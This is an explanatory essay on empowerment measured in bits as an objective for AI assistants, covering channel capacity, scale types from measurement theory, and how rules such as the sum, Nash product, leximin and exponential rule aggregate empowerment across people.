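# Scale, zero point and interpersonal comparability of empowerment measured in bits

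## What is empowerment in bits, and how could it be combined across people?

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment is a measure, in bits, of how much an agent's actions can change what happens next. A person who can bring about any one of eight outcomes at will has three bits of empowerment, and a person whose actions make no difference has none. Some researchers want AI systems to increase people's empowerment. Such a system would widen the range of things a person can bring about, instead of guessing what they want and supplying it. A system that helps more than one person needs a rule for combining their bits, because an act that adds to one person's empowerment may reduce another's.

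### The definition and its simplest cases

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted a single way to measure how well placed any organism is, whatever its body or needs. They thought sugar near a bacterium, money in a bank account and more legal moves in the board game Othello were all good for the same reason, that they leave more options open. Two actions can have the same result and one action can have several, so counting the available actions would measure this only crudely. Instead, they used Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication and treated the world as a noisy telephone line, with the action as the message sent and the later state of the world as the message received. The question was then how much an observer who saw only the later state could work out about the action.

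Shannon's theory has a quantity for this, called mutual information. Write A for the action, S for the later state, and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals log₂ k bits when k possibilities are equally likely. Then

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

The first term is the uncertainty about the later state before the observer knows the action, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference depends on how often the person takes each action, that is, on a probability distribution p(a). Klyubin and colleagues removed that dependence by taking the highest value that any distribution gives:

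E = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity. Empowerment, E, is the channel capacity from a person's actions to later states, and E_i is its value for person i.

Suppose a person can choose any one of k outcomes with certainty. The action then determines the outcome, so H(S | A) is 0 and E is the largest possible value of H(S). Entropy is largest when all k outcomes are equally likely, so E = log₂ k. A choice of two doors gives 1 bit, eight doors give 3 bits, and a single door gives 0. In *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive the same result for any world without chance, where empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

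Now suppose that the person's actions make no difference to the outcome. Knowing the action then doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the outcome, so the two terms cancel and E = 0. This holds whether the world stays the same or constantly changes. For example, someone watching the weather has no empowerment over it, however much it varies.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose a light switch does the opposite of what it should one time in ten. The lamp has two states, so H(S) is at most 1 bit, but the faults leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty even to an observer who knows the switch's position. Empowerment is therefore 0.53 bits. A second switch would add nothing if it could only turn the same lamp on and off with the same faults.

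Bits are easier to picture when converted back into a count. E bits of empowerment correspond to N = 2^E equally distinguishable outcomes, where N is the effective number of options. If a person can choose any of k outcomes for sure, N is k. For the faulty switch, N is about 1.4. Zero bits corresponds to N = 1, because nothing the person does affects the outcome. Each further bit doubles N, so 9 bits amount to 512 options and 10 bits to 1,024.

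The definition also needs a horizon, which is the number of time steps over which actions and their results count. Klyubin and colleagues let the agent perform a sequence of n actions and looked at the state after the last one. Many early examples use a grid of squares. On an open grid, a person who can stay put or move one square in any of four directions can reach 5 squares in one step, which is 2.3 bits. Lengthening only the horizon to five steps lets the same person reach 61 squares, which is 5.9 bits.

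Researchers also define the "later state" differently. Klyubin and colleagues used what the agent could sense at the end of the sequence, so effects the agent never perceived did not count. Work on assistance mostly uses the state of the world instead. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses the whole path through the window of time and lets the person react to events along the way. On the open floor, 3,125 different five-step paths lead to those 61 squares, so this version gives 11.6 bits, compared with 5.9 for the endpoint version.

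### Capacity and effective empowerment

The maximum in the definition is taken over every way a person might act, including ways they never would. Salge and colleagues stress that the result describes potential influence, which the agent need not use. This makes the maximum awkward to estimate from data, because data show only how people do behave.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) therefore drops the maximum. It defines effective empowerment as the mutual information between a person's actions and later states, given how the person actually behaves. A person who faces eight open doors and always takes the same one has a capacity of 3 bits but an effective empowerment of 0, because their action is never in doubt. If they use two of the doors equally often, their effective empowerment is 1 bit. Effective empowerment can never exceed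 capacity, because capacity is the maximum over all possible ways of behaving, including the person's actual one.

So a person of fixed habits can score low on the effective measure even when every option is open to them. Myers and colleagues still see a benefit in tying the measure to behaviour, beyond easier estimation, because it directs help towards the states people try to reach, whereas capacity counts all reachable states equally. Some papers define the effective version and then call it "empowerment" for short, which makes the two quantities easy to confuse. Here "empowerment" and E mean the capacity unless the text says otherwise.

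### From one person to several

The idea of having machines look after human empowerment goes back at least to Salge and Polani's *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017). They offered the measure as a working substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws. A robot using it could protect its human partner and respond to that person's actions without understanding human language or conventions.

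Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned this into a training objective and tested it. In their opening example, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person to pass through and two lead to the same place, so opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening the right two. In one experiment, a simulated person at the centre of a grid was trapped by blocks that an assistant could move. An assistant that tried to infer the person's goal, with every square as a candidate, got the person there in half of the trials. An assistant that raised the person's empowerment succeeded in all of them. However, the person then needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 in the best case for goal inference, where the assistant had only two candidate goals, one of them correct. For a study in which real users steered a simulated lunar lander, computing empowerment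 would have taken too long, so Du and colleagues used the variance of simulated final states instead, which is a sensible stand-in when the task is to help one person but is not measured in bits.

Myers and colleagues extended the approach to a cooperative cooking game, and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied it to language models that help people write code. The coding assistant fills in the predictable text and leaves the person the parts that require a real decision.

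Each of these methods assists one person. Myers and colleagues noted that someone would have to decide whom to empower, and warned practitioners to take care given past inequities in the distribution of power. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, then measured the effect on a person the assistant is not trying to help. They generated 400 small grid layouts, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant, and compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random. When the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, the bystander had less effective empowerment than with the random assistant in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities. When it inferred the user's goal instead, the range was 49% to 96%. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left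 the box there because moving it did not help the user.

The obvious remedy is to include both people in the objective. Yang and colleagues tried the simplest version, which adds the user's empowerment to the bystander's and comes from earlier work on coordinating artificial agents. They ran it on 106 further layouts in which an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, while the user collected less reward. The experiment cannot settle whether that trade was good. Yang and colleagues gave the two people equal weight, and they note that there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize".

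Even if everyone is weighted equally, a designer still has to decide whether a large gain for one person can make up for a small loss to another, and whether it matters which of them started with less. The designer can answer these questions with an aggregation rule, which ranks situations based on everyone's individual values. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, observe that the empowerment literature they build on does not cover aggregation across people. They derive their own rule from a list of axioms and apply it to a different measure, goal-attainment power, which is also in bits but is calculated from a person's chances of reaching each of many possible goals.

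### Four rules and one pair of situations

Four aggregation rules cover most of the ground between indifference to inequality and absolute priority for the worst off:

- The sum of bits adds up E_i over all people.
- The sum of logs adds up log E_i, which for positive values ranks situations as the Nash product, E₁ × E₂ × …, does.
- Leximin compares the worst-off people first, then the next worst off if those are level, and so on.
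- The exponential rule, which is Heitzig and Potham's and which welfare economists know as Kolm-Pollak, adds up −2^(−ξE_i), where a larger ξ means a stronger aversion to inequality.

Suppose an AI system can bring about one of two situations for two people, Ana and Ben. In the first, Ana has 1 bit of empowerment (2 effective options) and Ben has 9 bits (512 effective options). In the second, Ana has 3 bits (8 effective options) and Ben has 4 bits (16 effective options).

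| Rule | (1, 9) | (3, 4) | Better situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of bits | 10 | 7 | (1, 9) |
| Sum of logs (base 2) | 3.17 | 3.58 | (3, 4) |
| Leximin | lowest value is 1 | lowest value is 3 | (3, 4) |
| Exponential rule, ξ = 1 | −0.502 | −0.188 | (3, 4) |

The sum of bits ranks (1, 9) first, and the other three rules rank (3, 4) first. For the exponential rule, this depends on ξ. The rule puts (3, 4) clearly ahead when ξ is 1 or any other value well above 0.31. Below roughly 0.31, its aversion to inequality is too weak to offset Ben's larger total, so it ranks (1, 9) first, as the sum does.

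Before arguing about how much Ana's poor position ought to matter, we need to ask whether empowerment values in bits carry enough meaning to support any of the four verdicts. All four rely on the numbers in ways that the definition of channel capacity does not obviously justify. The sum favours (1, 9) because in moving to (3, 4) Ben would lose five bits and Ana would gain only two, which is a reason only if a bit of Ben's and a bit of Ana's are the same amount of something. Leximin favours (3, 4) because Ana's 1 is the lowest figure in either situation, which matters only if a lower figure for Ana than for Ben means that Ana has less.

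## What kind of scale do bits form?

If an AI system raises Ana's empowerment from 1 bit to 3, she can clearly influence more than before. It is less clear that she can influence three times as much, since her effective number of options has quadrupled from 2 to 8. This problem arises even before we compare Ana with anyone else, and resolving it requires knowing which features of a number carry information about the thing measured. For example, an object that goes from 30 to 60 centimetres has doubled in length, but one that goes from 30 to 60 degrees Celsius has not become twice as hot, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water.

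### Four types of scale

The usual classification of scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), a reply to a British scientific committee that had argued for seven years over whether human sensation could be measured. Stevens proposed classifying scales by how far their numbers can be changed and still serve the same purpose, with the numbers meaning less on scales that allow more changes.

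| Scale | Changes that leave the meaning intact | Example | Comparisons with a meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | More or less |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Degrees Celsius | Also larger and smaller differences |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Length | Also "twice as much" |
| Absolute | None | A count of eggs | Also the number itself |

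In 1946 Stevens treated counting as the foremost ratio scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, he later gave it a separate name because a count has a fixed, natural unit. The effective number of options, N, is a count when the results of a person's actions are certain.

A quantity measured in bits can also be expressed in other units. Shannon (1948) pointed out in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* that choosing the base of the logarithm amounts to choosing a unit. Base 10 gives decimal digits, each worth about 3.32 bits, so 3 bits become 0.90 decimal digits and 6 bits become 1.81. The second quantity is twice the first in either unit.

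Logarithmic scales often have an arbitrary zero as well. A sound level in decibels is the logarithm of a sound's intensity relative to some reference intensity, and a different reference would shift every reading by the same amount. Bits have a fixed zero because they are the logarithm of a count of options, and a count has no adjustable unit. The logarithm of one option is 0 in every base.

None of this yet makes bits a ratio scale. N and the square of E rise and fall in exactly the same situations as E, and it isn't obvious what would be wrong with reporting either one instead. Shannon wrote that, for a finite set of equally likely messages, the number of messages or any monotonic function of it could serve as a measure of information, so he began with an ordinal scale. He then gave reasons of convenience for choosing the logarithm. One was the intuition that two punched cards should store,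 and two identical channels should carry, twice as much information as one.

### Joining objects so that their values add

That intuition is about putting two things together, which is also how measurement theorists usually construct a ratio scale. The philosopher Nebel (2024), in *Extensive measurement in social choice*, sets out the method, which theorists call extensive measurement. It needs some objects, a way of comparing them and a way of joining them. With rods, the comparison is "at least as long as" and the joining consists of laying rods end to end. Five conditions have to hold:

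- If a is at least as long as b, and b at least as long as c, then a is at least as long as c.
- Of any two rods, one is at least as long as the other.
- Joining a to b and then adding c gives the same length as joining a to the combination of b and c.
- Joining the same rod to both a and b never changes which of them is longer.
- If a is longer than b, even slightly, then enough copies of a will make up for any other difference. For any rods c and d, some number of copies of a joined to c is at least as long as the same number of copies of b joined to d.

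A theorem from 1971, which Nebel takes from the standard treatise on measurement, connects these conditions to numbers. They hold exactly when one can give each object a number U that respects the order and also adds up:

U(a joined to b) = U(a) + U(b).

The only change still allowed is to multiply every value by the same positive number, because other changes can make true sums false. For example, two 1-metre rods make 2 metres when joined. Adding 10 to every value gives 11 + 11 = 12, and squaring every value gives 1 + 1 = 4, both of which are false. Converting to centimetres gives 100 + 100 = 200, which is true.

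Stevens thought that physical addition got more attention than it deserved. He argued that someone with three suitably built balances could make a full set of standard weights without putting two of them in the same pan. Combining objects is therefore only one way to establish a ratio scale, though it is easy to do with channels.

### Two channels side by side

Suppose Ana has two independent dials, one for her heating and one for her lights, each with eight settings. Each dial gives her 3 bits. Using both, she can bring about any of 8 × 8 = 64 combinations, which is 6 bits.

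The bits also add when the results are uncertain. Write A₁ and S₁ for the action and outcome on one channel, and A₂ and S₂ for those on the other. Because the channels do not interfere, an observer who knows both actions is left with an uncertainty of H(S₁ | A₁) + H(S₂ | A₂). Before learning the actions, the observer's uncertainty about the two outcomes is at most H(S₁) + H(S₂), and it reaches that maximum when the outcomes are independent of each other. Subtracting, the mutual information for the pair can be no more than the sum of the separate amounts, and therefore no more than C₁ + C₂. Ana attains this limit by using each channel in its own best way and letting neither choice depend on the other. Hence

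C = C₁ + C₂.

Two of the faulty light switches from earlier, each with its own lamp, give 0.53 + 0.53 = 1.06 bits.

Channels therefore meet all five conditions when they are joined by being used side by side, so capacity in bits is a ratio scale. Six bits are twice three bits in the same sense that six metres are twice three metres, because two three-bit channels make a six-bit channel just as two three-metre lengths make a six-metre length.

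Other plausible measures of a person's options lack this property. In *The Zero Error Capacity of a Noisy Channel* (1956), Shannon studied messages that cannot be mistaken for one another. One of his examples works like a panel with five buttons in a ring and a light between each pair of neighbours. Pressing a button turns on one of the two lights beside it, at random. If Ana wants outcomes that nobody could confuse, she can use only two of the buttons, which gives her 1 bit, because any three would include two neighbours that share a light. With two such panels, Shannon found five safe combinations. If the buttons are numbered from 0 to 4 around the ring, these are 00, 12, 24, 31 and 43. Five combinations come to 2.32 bits, which is more than the 2 bits given by adding the panels' separate values.

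The ordinary capacity of the same panel is 1.32 bits if the two lights beside a button are equally likely, and two panels have exactly double that. Capacities add in this way because they allow for errors that become rare over many uses. Shannon proved that over a large number of uses, n, a channel of capacity C can carry about 2^(nC) messages with as small a risk of error as one likes. Fractional values such as the faulty switch's N of 1.4 therefore have a meaning, but only as long-run rates. Someone who flips that switch once has a 90% chance of getting the light they want. The long-run interpretation is a considerable idealisation for decisions made only once, such as whether to emigrate.

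### One channel or the other

Now suppose Ana has a free evening and can go to one of eight films or one of eight concerts. Each list on its own would give her 3 bits. She can go to only one event, so she has 16 possible outcomes and 4 bits.

Shannon gave the general formula in 1948, for channels whose signals fall into groups that noise never mixes up. With two groups it becomes

2^C = 2^C₁ + 2^C₂.

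Since N = 2^E, this means that the option counts add and the bits do not. The formula comes from asking how often Ana should use each channel. Say that she uses the first with probability q. An observer who sees the outcome learns which channel she used, which is worth h(q) bits, where h(q) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities q and 1 − q. The observer also learns what the channel itself conveys, so the total is

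h(q) + qC₁ + (1 − q)C₂.

This is largest when q = 2^C₁ / (2^C₁ + 2^C₂), and substituting that value gives the formula. For the films and concerts, q is one half. Ana gets 3 bits from choosing within a list and 1 more from choosing between the lists.

| The two channels | Used side by side | Used either-or |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits and 3 bits (N = 8 and 8) | 6 bits, N = 64 | 4 bits, N = 16 |
| 1 bit and 9 bits (N = 2 and 512) | 10 bits, N = 1,024 | 9.006 bits, N = 514 |
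| 0 bits and 0 bits (N = 1 and 1) | 0 bits, N = 1 | 1 bit, N = 2 |

In the unequal pair, a 1-bit channel adds a full bit to a 9-bit channel if the person can use both, but less than a hundredth of a bit if they have to choose between them. In the last row, a channel with a single forced outcome adds nothing when used alongside another channel, but adds one option when offered as an alternative. For example, two corridors that each lead to a different room give no influence separately, but a person who can choose between them has 1 bit.

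In the 1956 paper, Shannon called these arrangements the product and the sum of two channels, and described them as the "two natural ways" of making one channel out of two. They follow the rules of multiplication and addition, which let him write polynomials in channels.

The either-or arrangement also meets the five conditions, with the same ordering of channels by capacity. The theorem therefore applies to it too, but the measure that adds up is now N, the option count. Bits and option counts always rank channels in the same order, but neither is a fixed multiple of the other, so "twice as much" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the parts combine. For example, nine two-way switches side by side make up a 9-bit channel, so it is nine times as large as a 1-bit channel. If the person may use only one of the switches, it takes 256 of them to make up a 9-bit channel, so it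 is also correct to call it 256 times as large.

Electrical resistance has the same peculiarity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives resistors in series as an example of joining that produces addition, and two 3-ohm resistors in series make 6 ohms. In parallel they make 1.5 ohms, because conductance, the reciprocal of resistance, adds instead. An electrician can look at the circuit to see which quantity to add, but a person's life contains both arrangements. Ana can use her heating dial alongside almost everything else she does, while her films and concerts compete for the same evening, though they would compete less over a longer horizon.

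One might still prefer bits for practical reasons. Shannon observed that engineering quantities such as time, bandwidth and the number of relays tend to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of possibilities. Adding one relay doubles the number of states and adds one bit. If providing influence takes about the same resources per bit, a budget in bits is convenient for whoever provides it, but that is no reason to think that bits are what should be shared fairly. Going from 1 bit to 2 adds 2 options, and going from 8 bits to 9 adds 256. Measurement theory gives no grounds for calling these gains equal or unequal in terms of fairness, because bits and the number of options are both ratio scales.

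### The logarithm in goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham face the same choice with their own measure, goal-attainment power, and use an axiom to make it. For each possible goal, they take the probability that the person would reach it, discounted for delay, and raise this to a power ζ greater than 1, so that reliable chances count for more. X is the sum of the results over all goals. If the person can choose among k goals and reach any of them for sure, X is k, so X corresponds to N in empowerment.

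Their first six axioms fix this total, X, but allow power to be any continuous increasing function of it, so they produce only an ordinal scale. The seventh, Composition Additivity, concerns two games that do not interact. A goal in the combined game consists of one goal from each, and the axiom requires the person's power in the combined game to equal the sum of their powers in the two. Because the games are independent, the chances multiply, so X for the pair is X₁ × X₂. The only continuous increasing functions that turn products into sums are logarithms, so power in bits is I = log₂ X.

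The axiom is therefore equivalent to side-by-side addition. Suppose it had instead concerned a person who may play either game, with both lists of goals open to them. If they always pick the right game for their goal, the total is X₁ + X₂. Requiring power to add in that case would have made power proportional to X, with no logarithm.

A year earlier, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, had called the same logarithm a "somewhat arbitrary" choice. They wanted to measure power in bits, and noted that it would then add up over independent games if people were fully rational. They said the choice mattered little because combining people's power would involve a further transformation anyway. Their exponential rule uses 2^(−ξI), which equals X^(−ξ), so the logarithm cancels. The earlier description seems more candid to me, because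 the axiom shows what follows from wanting power to add up over independent games but gives no reason to want that.

The additivity also does not extend to groups. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that they cannot require it when there are several people. Their measure of a group's power is −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξI) over its members. With ξ = 1, if one game gives Ana 1 bit and Ben 3, and another gives Ana 3 bits and Ben 1, the group's power is 0.68 in each. When they play both games, Ana and Ben have 4 bits each and the group's power is 3, more than twice the 1.36 that addition would give. The inequalities in the two games cancel out, and the measure is higher when the same total is shared more equally.

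Nebel examines what follows if addition is required at the group level. If welfare is extensively measurable and comparable between people, and the overall ranking of situations also meets the five conditions, then a few further requirements, such as treating people alike, leave only the ranking by total welfare. A parallel argument for empowerment would lead to the sum of bits if situations combine side by side, and to the sum of option counts if they combine either-or. But anyone who cares about inequality can object to applying the fourth condition to the overall ranking, because it would forbid an added benefit from changing which of two situations is better. An egalitarian expects such changes when the benefit goes to someone who has little in one situation and plenty in the other.

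### Influence and its importance to a person

Nebel opens with a complaint from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who said he would have liked to be a utilitarian but asked, "What are those objects we are adding up?" People know what it means to add two heights or two masses, but it is unclear what it would mean to add one person's intelligence to another's, or the hardness of two minerals. Nebel regards it as an open question whether well-being can be measured the way mass can, and merely assumes that it can to see what would follow.

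Like mass, channel capacity has a ratio scale. But it measures a physical relation between actions and outcomes. How much that relation matters to the person is a separate quantity, and measuring it would need its own way of comparing and combining amounts. Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory as irrelevant to the engineering problem. A choice among eight ringtones has the same capacity as a choice among eight careers, and three times the capacity of the choice whether to have an operation.

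An ordering by importance might not meet the five conditions. Ana may care more about choosing her dessert than choosing her wine, but if she also gets to choose the main course, choosing the wine may become more important to her than choosing the dessert. This would break the fourth condition, even though the three choices are physically independent. Even if importance forms a ratio scale, it need not be proportional to capacity. Amounts of money can be added together, but few people would say that doubling someone's income makes them twice as well off.

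Importance could still be measurable without joining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes additive conjoint measurement, which builds scales for two attributes from their joint effect, as when one measures the temperature and pressure of a gas through its volume. For empowerment, a researcher might ask how much income Ana would give up for various gains in influence. If her answers were regular enough, they would yield a scale of importance on which differences are meaningful. The researcher would need her answers to find out whether that scale is proportional to bits, to option counts or to neither.

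## What does each aggregation rule require of the scale?

For one person, bits form a ratio scale, with a fixed zero and an arbitrary unit. An aggregation rule may need more information than this scale provides, or less. Leximin, for example, depends only on whose figure is lowest, so it doesn't use the fact that six bits are twice three. Economists test what a rule needs by changing everyone's numbers systematically and checking whether the ranking of situations changes. If it does, the rule depends on something that the change did not preserve.

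### Sen's framework and the invariance test

The method grew out of an impossibility theorem. In 1951, Arrow proved that no rule for ranking a society's alternatives can meet a short list of reasonable conditions if it uses only each person's own ranking of them. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that such rankings contain too little information. In Sen's version, each person has a function that assigns a number to every alternative, and a social welfare functional is a rule that turns everyone's functions into one overall ranking.

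The numbers usually measure well-being, but the mathematics doesn't depend on that. The survey *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) refers to evaluations instead of utilities, and mentions life expectancy and a person's set of opportunities as other things the numbers could measure. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) allows an index of "advantage" that combines what people do with what they have the opportunity to do. Empowerment, E_i, can therefore take the place of utility.

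All four aggregation rules depend only on the list of numbers, so two situations that give everyone the same numbers must be equally good. That is plausible for well-being, since it is hard to see how one situation could be better than another if it is better for nobody. Substituting empowerment for well-being makes a choice of ringtones for everyone as good as an equally wide choice of careers. Anyone who finds that absurd can still use the rules, but only to assess one aspect of a situation.

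Now suppose that some change to the numbers would leave the facts they record untouched. Information invariance is the requirement that such a change also leave the ranking untouched. In symbols, if u and v are two lists of values and φ is a permissible change, then u ranks at least as high as v exactly when φ(u) ranks at least as high as φ(v). Five kinds of change matter here:

- a common shift, which replaces every E_i with E_i + a;
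- separate shifts, E_i + a_i, where the constant can differ from person to person;
- a common rescaling, bE_i, with b positive;
- separate rescalings, b_iE_i;
- a common increasing change, f(E_i), where f can be any function that keeps the order, such as 2 to the power E_i.

The more changes to the numbers are permissible, the less the numbers mean and the fewer rules pass the test. Arrow's problem is an extreme case, where each person's numbers can be separately changed by any increasing function. Comparing (1, 9) with (3, 4) then shows only that Ana does better in the second situation and Ben in the first. If a rule ranks (3, 4) higher, it must favour Ana in every such conflict, so it must also rank (9, 1) above (4, 3). But a rule that treats people alike cannot distinguish (9, 1) from (1, 9), or (4, 3) from (3, 4), so it must also rank (1, 9) above (3, 4), which is a contradiction. Favouring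 Ben leads to the same contradiction. A tie fails as well, because (3, 4) and (3.5, 5) would then both be level with (1, 9), although (3.5, 5) is better than (3, 4) for both people.

Measuring the size of each person's own gains and losses does not help if nothing connects one person's numbers with another's. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) explains that shifting and rescaling a person's numbers can turn any two figures into any other two in the same order. Comparing two situations involves only two figures per person, so the argument about Ana and Ben still holds. Every usable rule needs some link between people, and different rules need different links.

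### The sum needs comparable units

Adding 10 to each of Ana's figures and leaving Ben's alone turns (1, 9) and (3, 4) into (11, 9) and (13, 4). The totals rise from 10 and 7 to 20 and 17, and the first situation is still ahead by 3. Ana's constant is in both totals, so it cancels, and the ranking depends only on her gain of two bits and Ben's loss of five in moving from the first situation to the second.

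Adding a different constant to each person's bits therefore doesn't change how the sum ranks outcomes. The sum would work even if each person's zero were arbitrary and nobody could say whether Ana had more empowerment than Ben. It does require unit comparability, so that we can weigh her gain against his loss.

A rule can ignore levels even if they are meaningful. Someone can believe that Ana has less than Ben and still think that only gains and losses should count. D'Aspremont and Gevers mention the usual complaint that the sum is insensitive to how well off people are and how unequal they are.

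### The sum of logs needs a true zero

Adding the same number of bits to everyone is a milder change than adding a different number to each person, but it can still change how the sum of logs ranks two outcomes. The sum of logs ranks (3, 4) above (1, 9), but adding 4 bits to everyone turns these into (7, 8) and (5, 13) and reverses the ranking.

| Rule | (1, 9) and (3, 4) | (5, 13) and (7, 8) |
|---|---|---|
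| Sum of bits | 10 > 7 | 18 > 15 |
| Nash product | 9 < 12 | 65 > 56 |
| Leximin (lowest value) | 1 < 3 | 5 < 7 |
| Exponential rule, ξ = 1 | −0.502 < −0.188 | −0.031 < −0.012 |

Only the product ranks the two situations differently after the shift. It ranks situations by proportional changes, which depend on where zero is. Before the shift, moving from (1, 9) to (3, 4) triples Ana's figure and reduces Ben's to four ninths of its value, so the product rises by a third. After the shift, the same move takes Ana from 5 to 7 and Ben from 13 to 8, so the product falls by about 14%.

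The sum of logs ranks two situations the same way even if each person's empowerment is rescaled separately. Multiplying person i's empowerment E_i by a positive constant b_i gives log(b_iE_i) = log b_i + log E_i, which adds the same log b_i to the sum in both situations. For example, if Ana has 5 bits and Ben 2 in one situation, and they have 3 and 3.5 in the other, the second ranks higher because a larger product means a larger sum of logs, and the products are 10 and 10.5. Tripling Ben's figures changes the products to 30 and 31.5, so the second situation still ranks higher.

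| Rule | (5, 2) and (3, 3.5) | (5, 6) and (3, 10.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of bits | 7 > 6.5 | 11 < 13.5 |
| Nash product | 10 < 10.5 | 30 < 31.5 |
| Leximin (lowest value) | 2 < 3 | 5 > 3 |
| Exponential rule, ξ = 1 | −0.281 < −0.213 | −0.047 > −0.126 |

This time, every rule except the product changes its ranking of the situations. The sum's ranking changes because Ben's gain grows from 1.5 to 4.5 bits, and leximin's changes because Ben is no longer the worse off of the two in the first situation. Both examples are plausible, since modelling choices such as the horizon can shift or rescale figures in these ways.

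The sum of logs thus doesn't need comparable units, which is attractive to anyone who doubts that Ana's bit equals Ben's. It still relies on a comparison between the two people, because, as d'Aspremont and Gevers point out, a fixed zero is itself information that everyone shares. The rule also gives a doubling of Ana's empowerment the same weight as a doubling of Ben's, which is a judgement about fairness that no measurement could supply.

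John Nash's original 1950 rule needs no natural zero because it measures each person's gain over a status quo, but the ranking can depend on which status quo is chosen. If Ana would otherwise have 0.5 bits and Ben 3, their gains are 0.5 and 6 in situation (1, 9), and 2.5 and 1 in situation (3, 4). The products of the gains are 3 and 2.5, so (1, 9) ranks higher, whereas (3, 4) ranks higher when the baseline is zero bits. Nash's rule also doesn't rank situations that leave anyone below the status quo.

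### Leximin needs comparable levels

Leximin uses only the order of the values, so applying the same increasing transformation to everyone's values leaves its ranking unchanged. It therefore gives the same ranking in bits as in option counts, and someone who cannot decide which is the right measure of influence can still apply it. In the usual pair, the lowest values are 1 and 3 in bits and 2 and 8 in options, so (3, 4) ranks higher either way. The sum can rank outcomes differently on the two scales. It ranks (4, 4) above (1, 6) in bits, by 8 to 7, but (1, 6) above (4, 4) in options, by 66 to 32.

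However, leximin has to rank one person's level against another's. Adding 10 to Ana's figures alone makes Ben's figure the lowest in both options, 4 in (3, 4) and 9 in (1, 9), so leximin switches from the first option to the second. Leximin therefore needs level comparability, but the sum does not.

A rule that uses only order also does not account for the size of gains and losses. Leximin ranks (1.01, 1.01) above (1, 9), although Ana gains a hundredth of a bit and Ben loses almost eight bits. According to d'Aspremont and Gevers, critics object to leximin because it imposes such large losses for even the slightest gain to the worst off.

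### Exponential and power rules

Under the exponential rule, adding *a* bits to everyone's empowerment multiplies every term by 2^(−ξa), so all totals shrink in the same proportion and keep their order. In the first table, adding 4 bits divided both totals by 16. If the shift differs from person to person, the terms shrink in different proportions and the order can change.

Rescaling, by contrast, can change the ranking even when it is the same for everyone. Suppose an engineer converts the usual pair from bits to decimal digits but keeps ξ = 1. The situations become roughly (0.30, 2.71) and (0.90, 1.20), and the totals are −0.965 and −0.969. The rule now ranks the situation with Ben's 9 bits first, although only the base of the logarithm has changed. To prevent this, the engineer has to convert ξ as well, from 1 per bit to 3.32 per decimal digit.

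Another family of rules, associated with the economist Anthony Atkinson, applies a power function to each value before adding. Such a rule might add up the square roots of everyone's bits, or the negatives of their reciprocals. Multiplying everyone's bits by b multiplies every term by the same power of b, so the ranking doesn't change. Adding the same number of bits to everyone can change the ranking. With negative reciprocals, (3, 4) beats (1, 9) by −0.58 to −1.11, but after adding 10 bits to everyone, (11, 19) beats (13, 14) by −0.144 to −0.148.

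| Rule | Survives | Can change under | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of bits | Separate shifts, common rescaling | Separate rescalings | Comparable units |
| Sum of logs | Separate rescalings | Common shift | True zero and positive values |
| Leximin | Any common increasing change | Separate shifts, separate rescalings | Comparable levels |
| Exponential rule | Common shift | Separate shifts, common rescaling with ξ fixed | Comparable levels and units, and a unit for ξ |
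| Power rules | Common rescaling | Common shift, separate rescalings | Comparable levels and units, and a true zero |

### When only one rule is left

The table lists what each rule can withstand. Economists have also proved results in the opposite direction, in which a set of permissible changes and a few ethical conditions together leave only one rule or one family. Blackorby and Bossert credit the development of this approach to Sen, Roberts, and d'Aspremont and Gevers, in papers from the 1970s and 1980. The ethical conditions are mostly mild:

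- Anonymity means that swapping people's values makes no difference.
- Weak Pareto means that a situation is better if everyone has more.
- Strong Pareto means that it is better if someone has more and nobody has less.
- Continuity means that tiny changes in the values never cause a jump in the ranking.

If each person's figures may be shifted separately, anonymity and weak Pareto leave the sum as the only possible rule. An example with numbers shows the proof, which d'Aspremont and Gevers trace to the mathematician John Milnor in 1954. The situations (1, 9) and (4, 6) have the same total. Subtracting 1 from Ana's figure and 6 from Ben's in both situations gives (0, 3) and (3, 0). These are the same values with the people swapped, so by anonymity they are equally good, and so are (1, 9) and (4, 6). But (4, 6) is better for both people than (3, 4), so (1, 9) must also rank above (3, 4). Nobody's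 figure drops below zero at any step, so the argument applies to empowerment.

Taking logarithms turns a separate rescaling of each person's values into a separate shift, so the result for sums under separate shifts becomes a result for products under separate rescalings. In d'Aspremont and Gevers's version, where all values are positive, the Nash product is the only rule that satisfies continuity, strong Pareto and anonymity and gives the same ranking when each person's values are rescaled separately.

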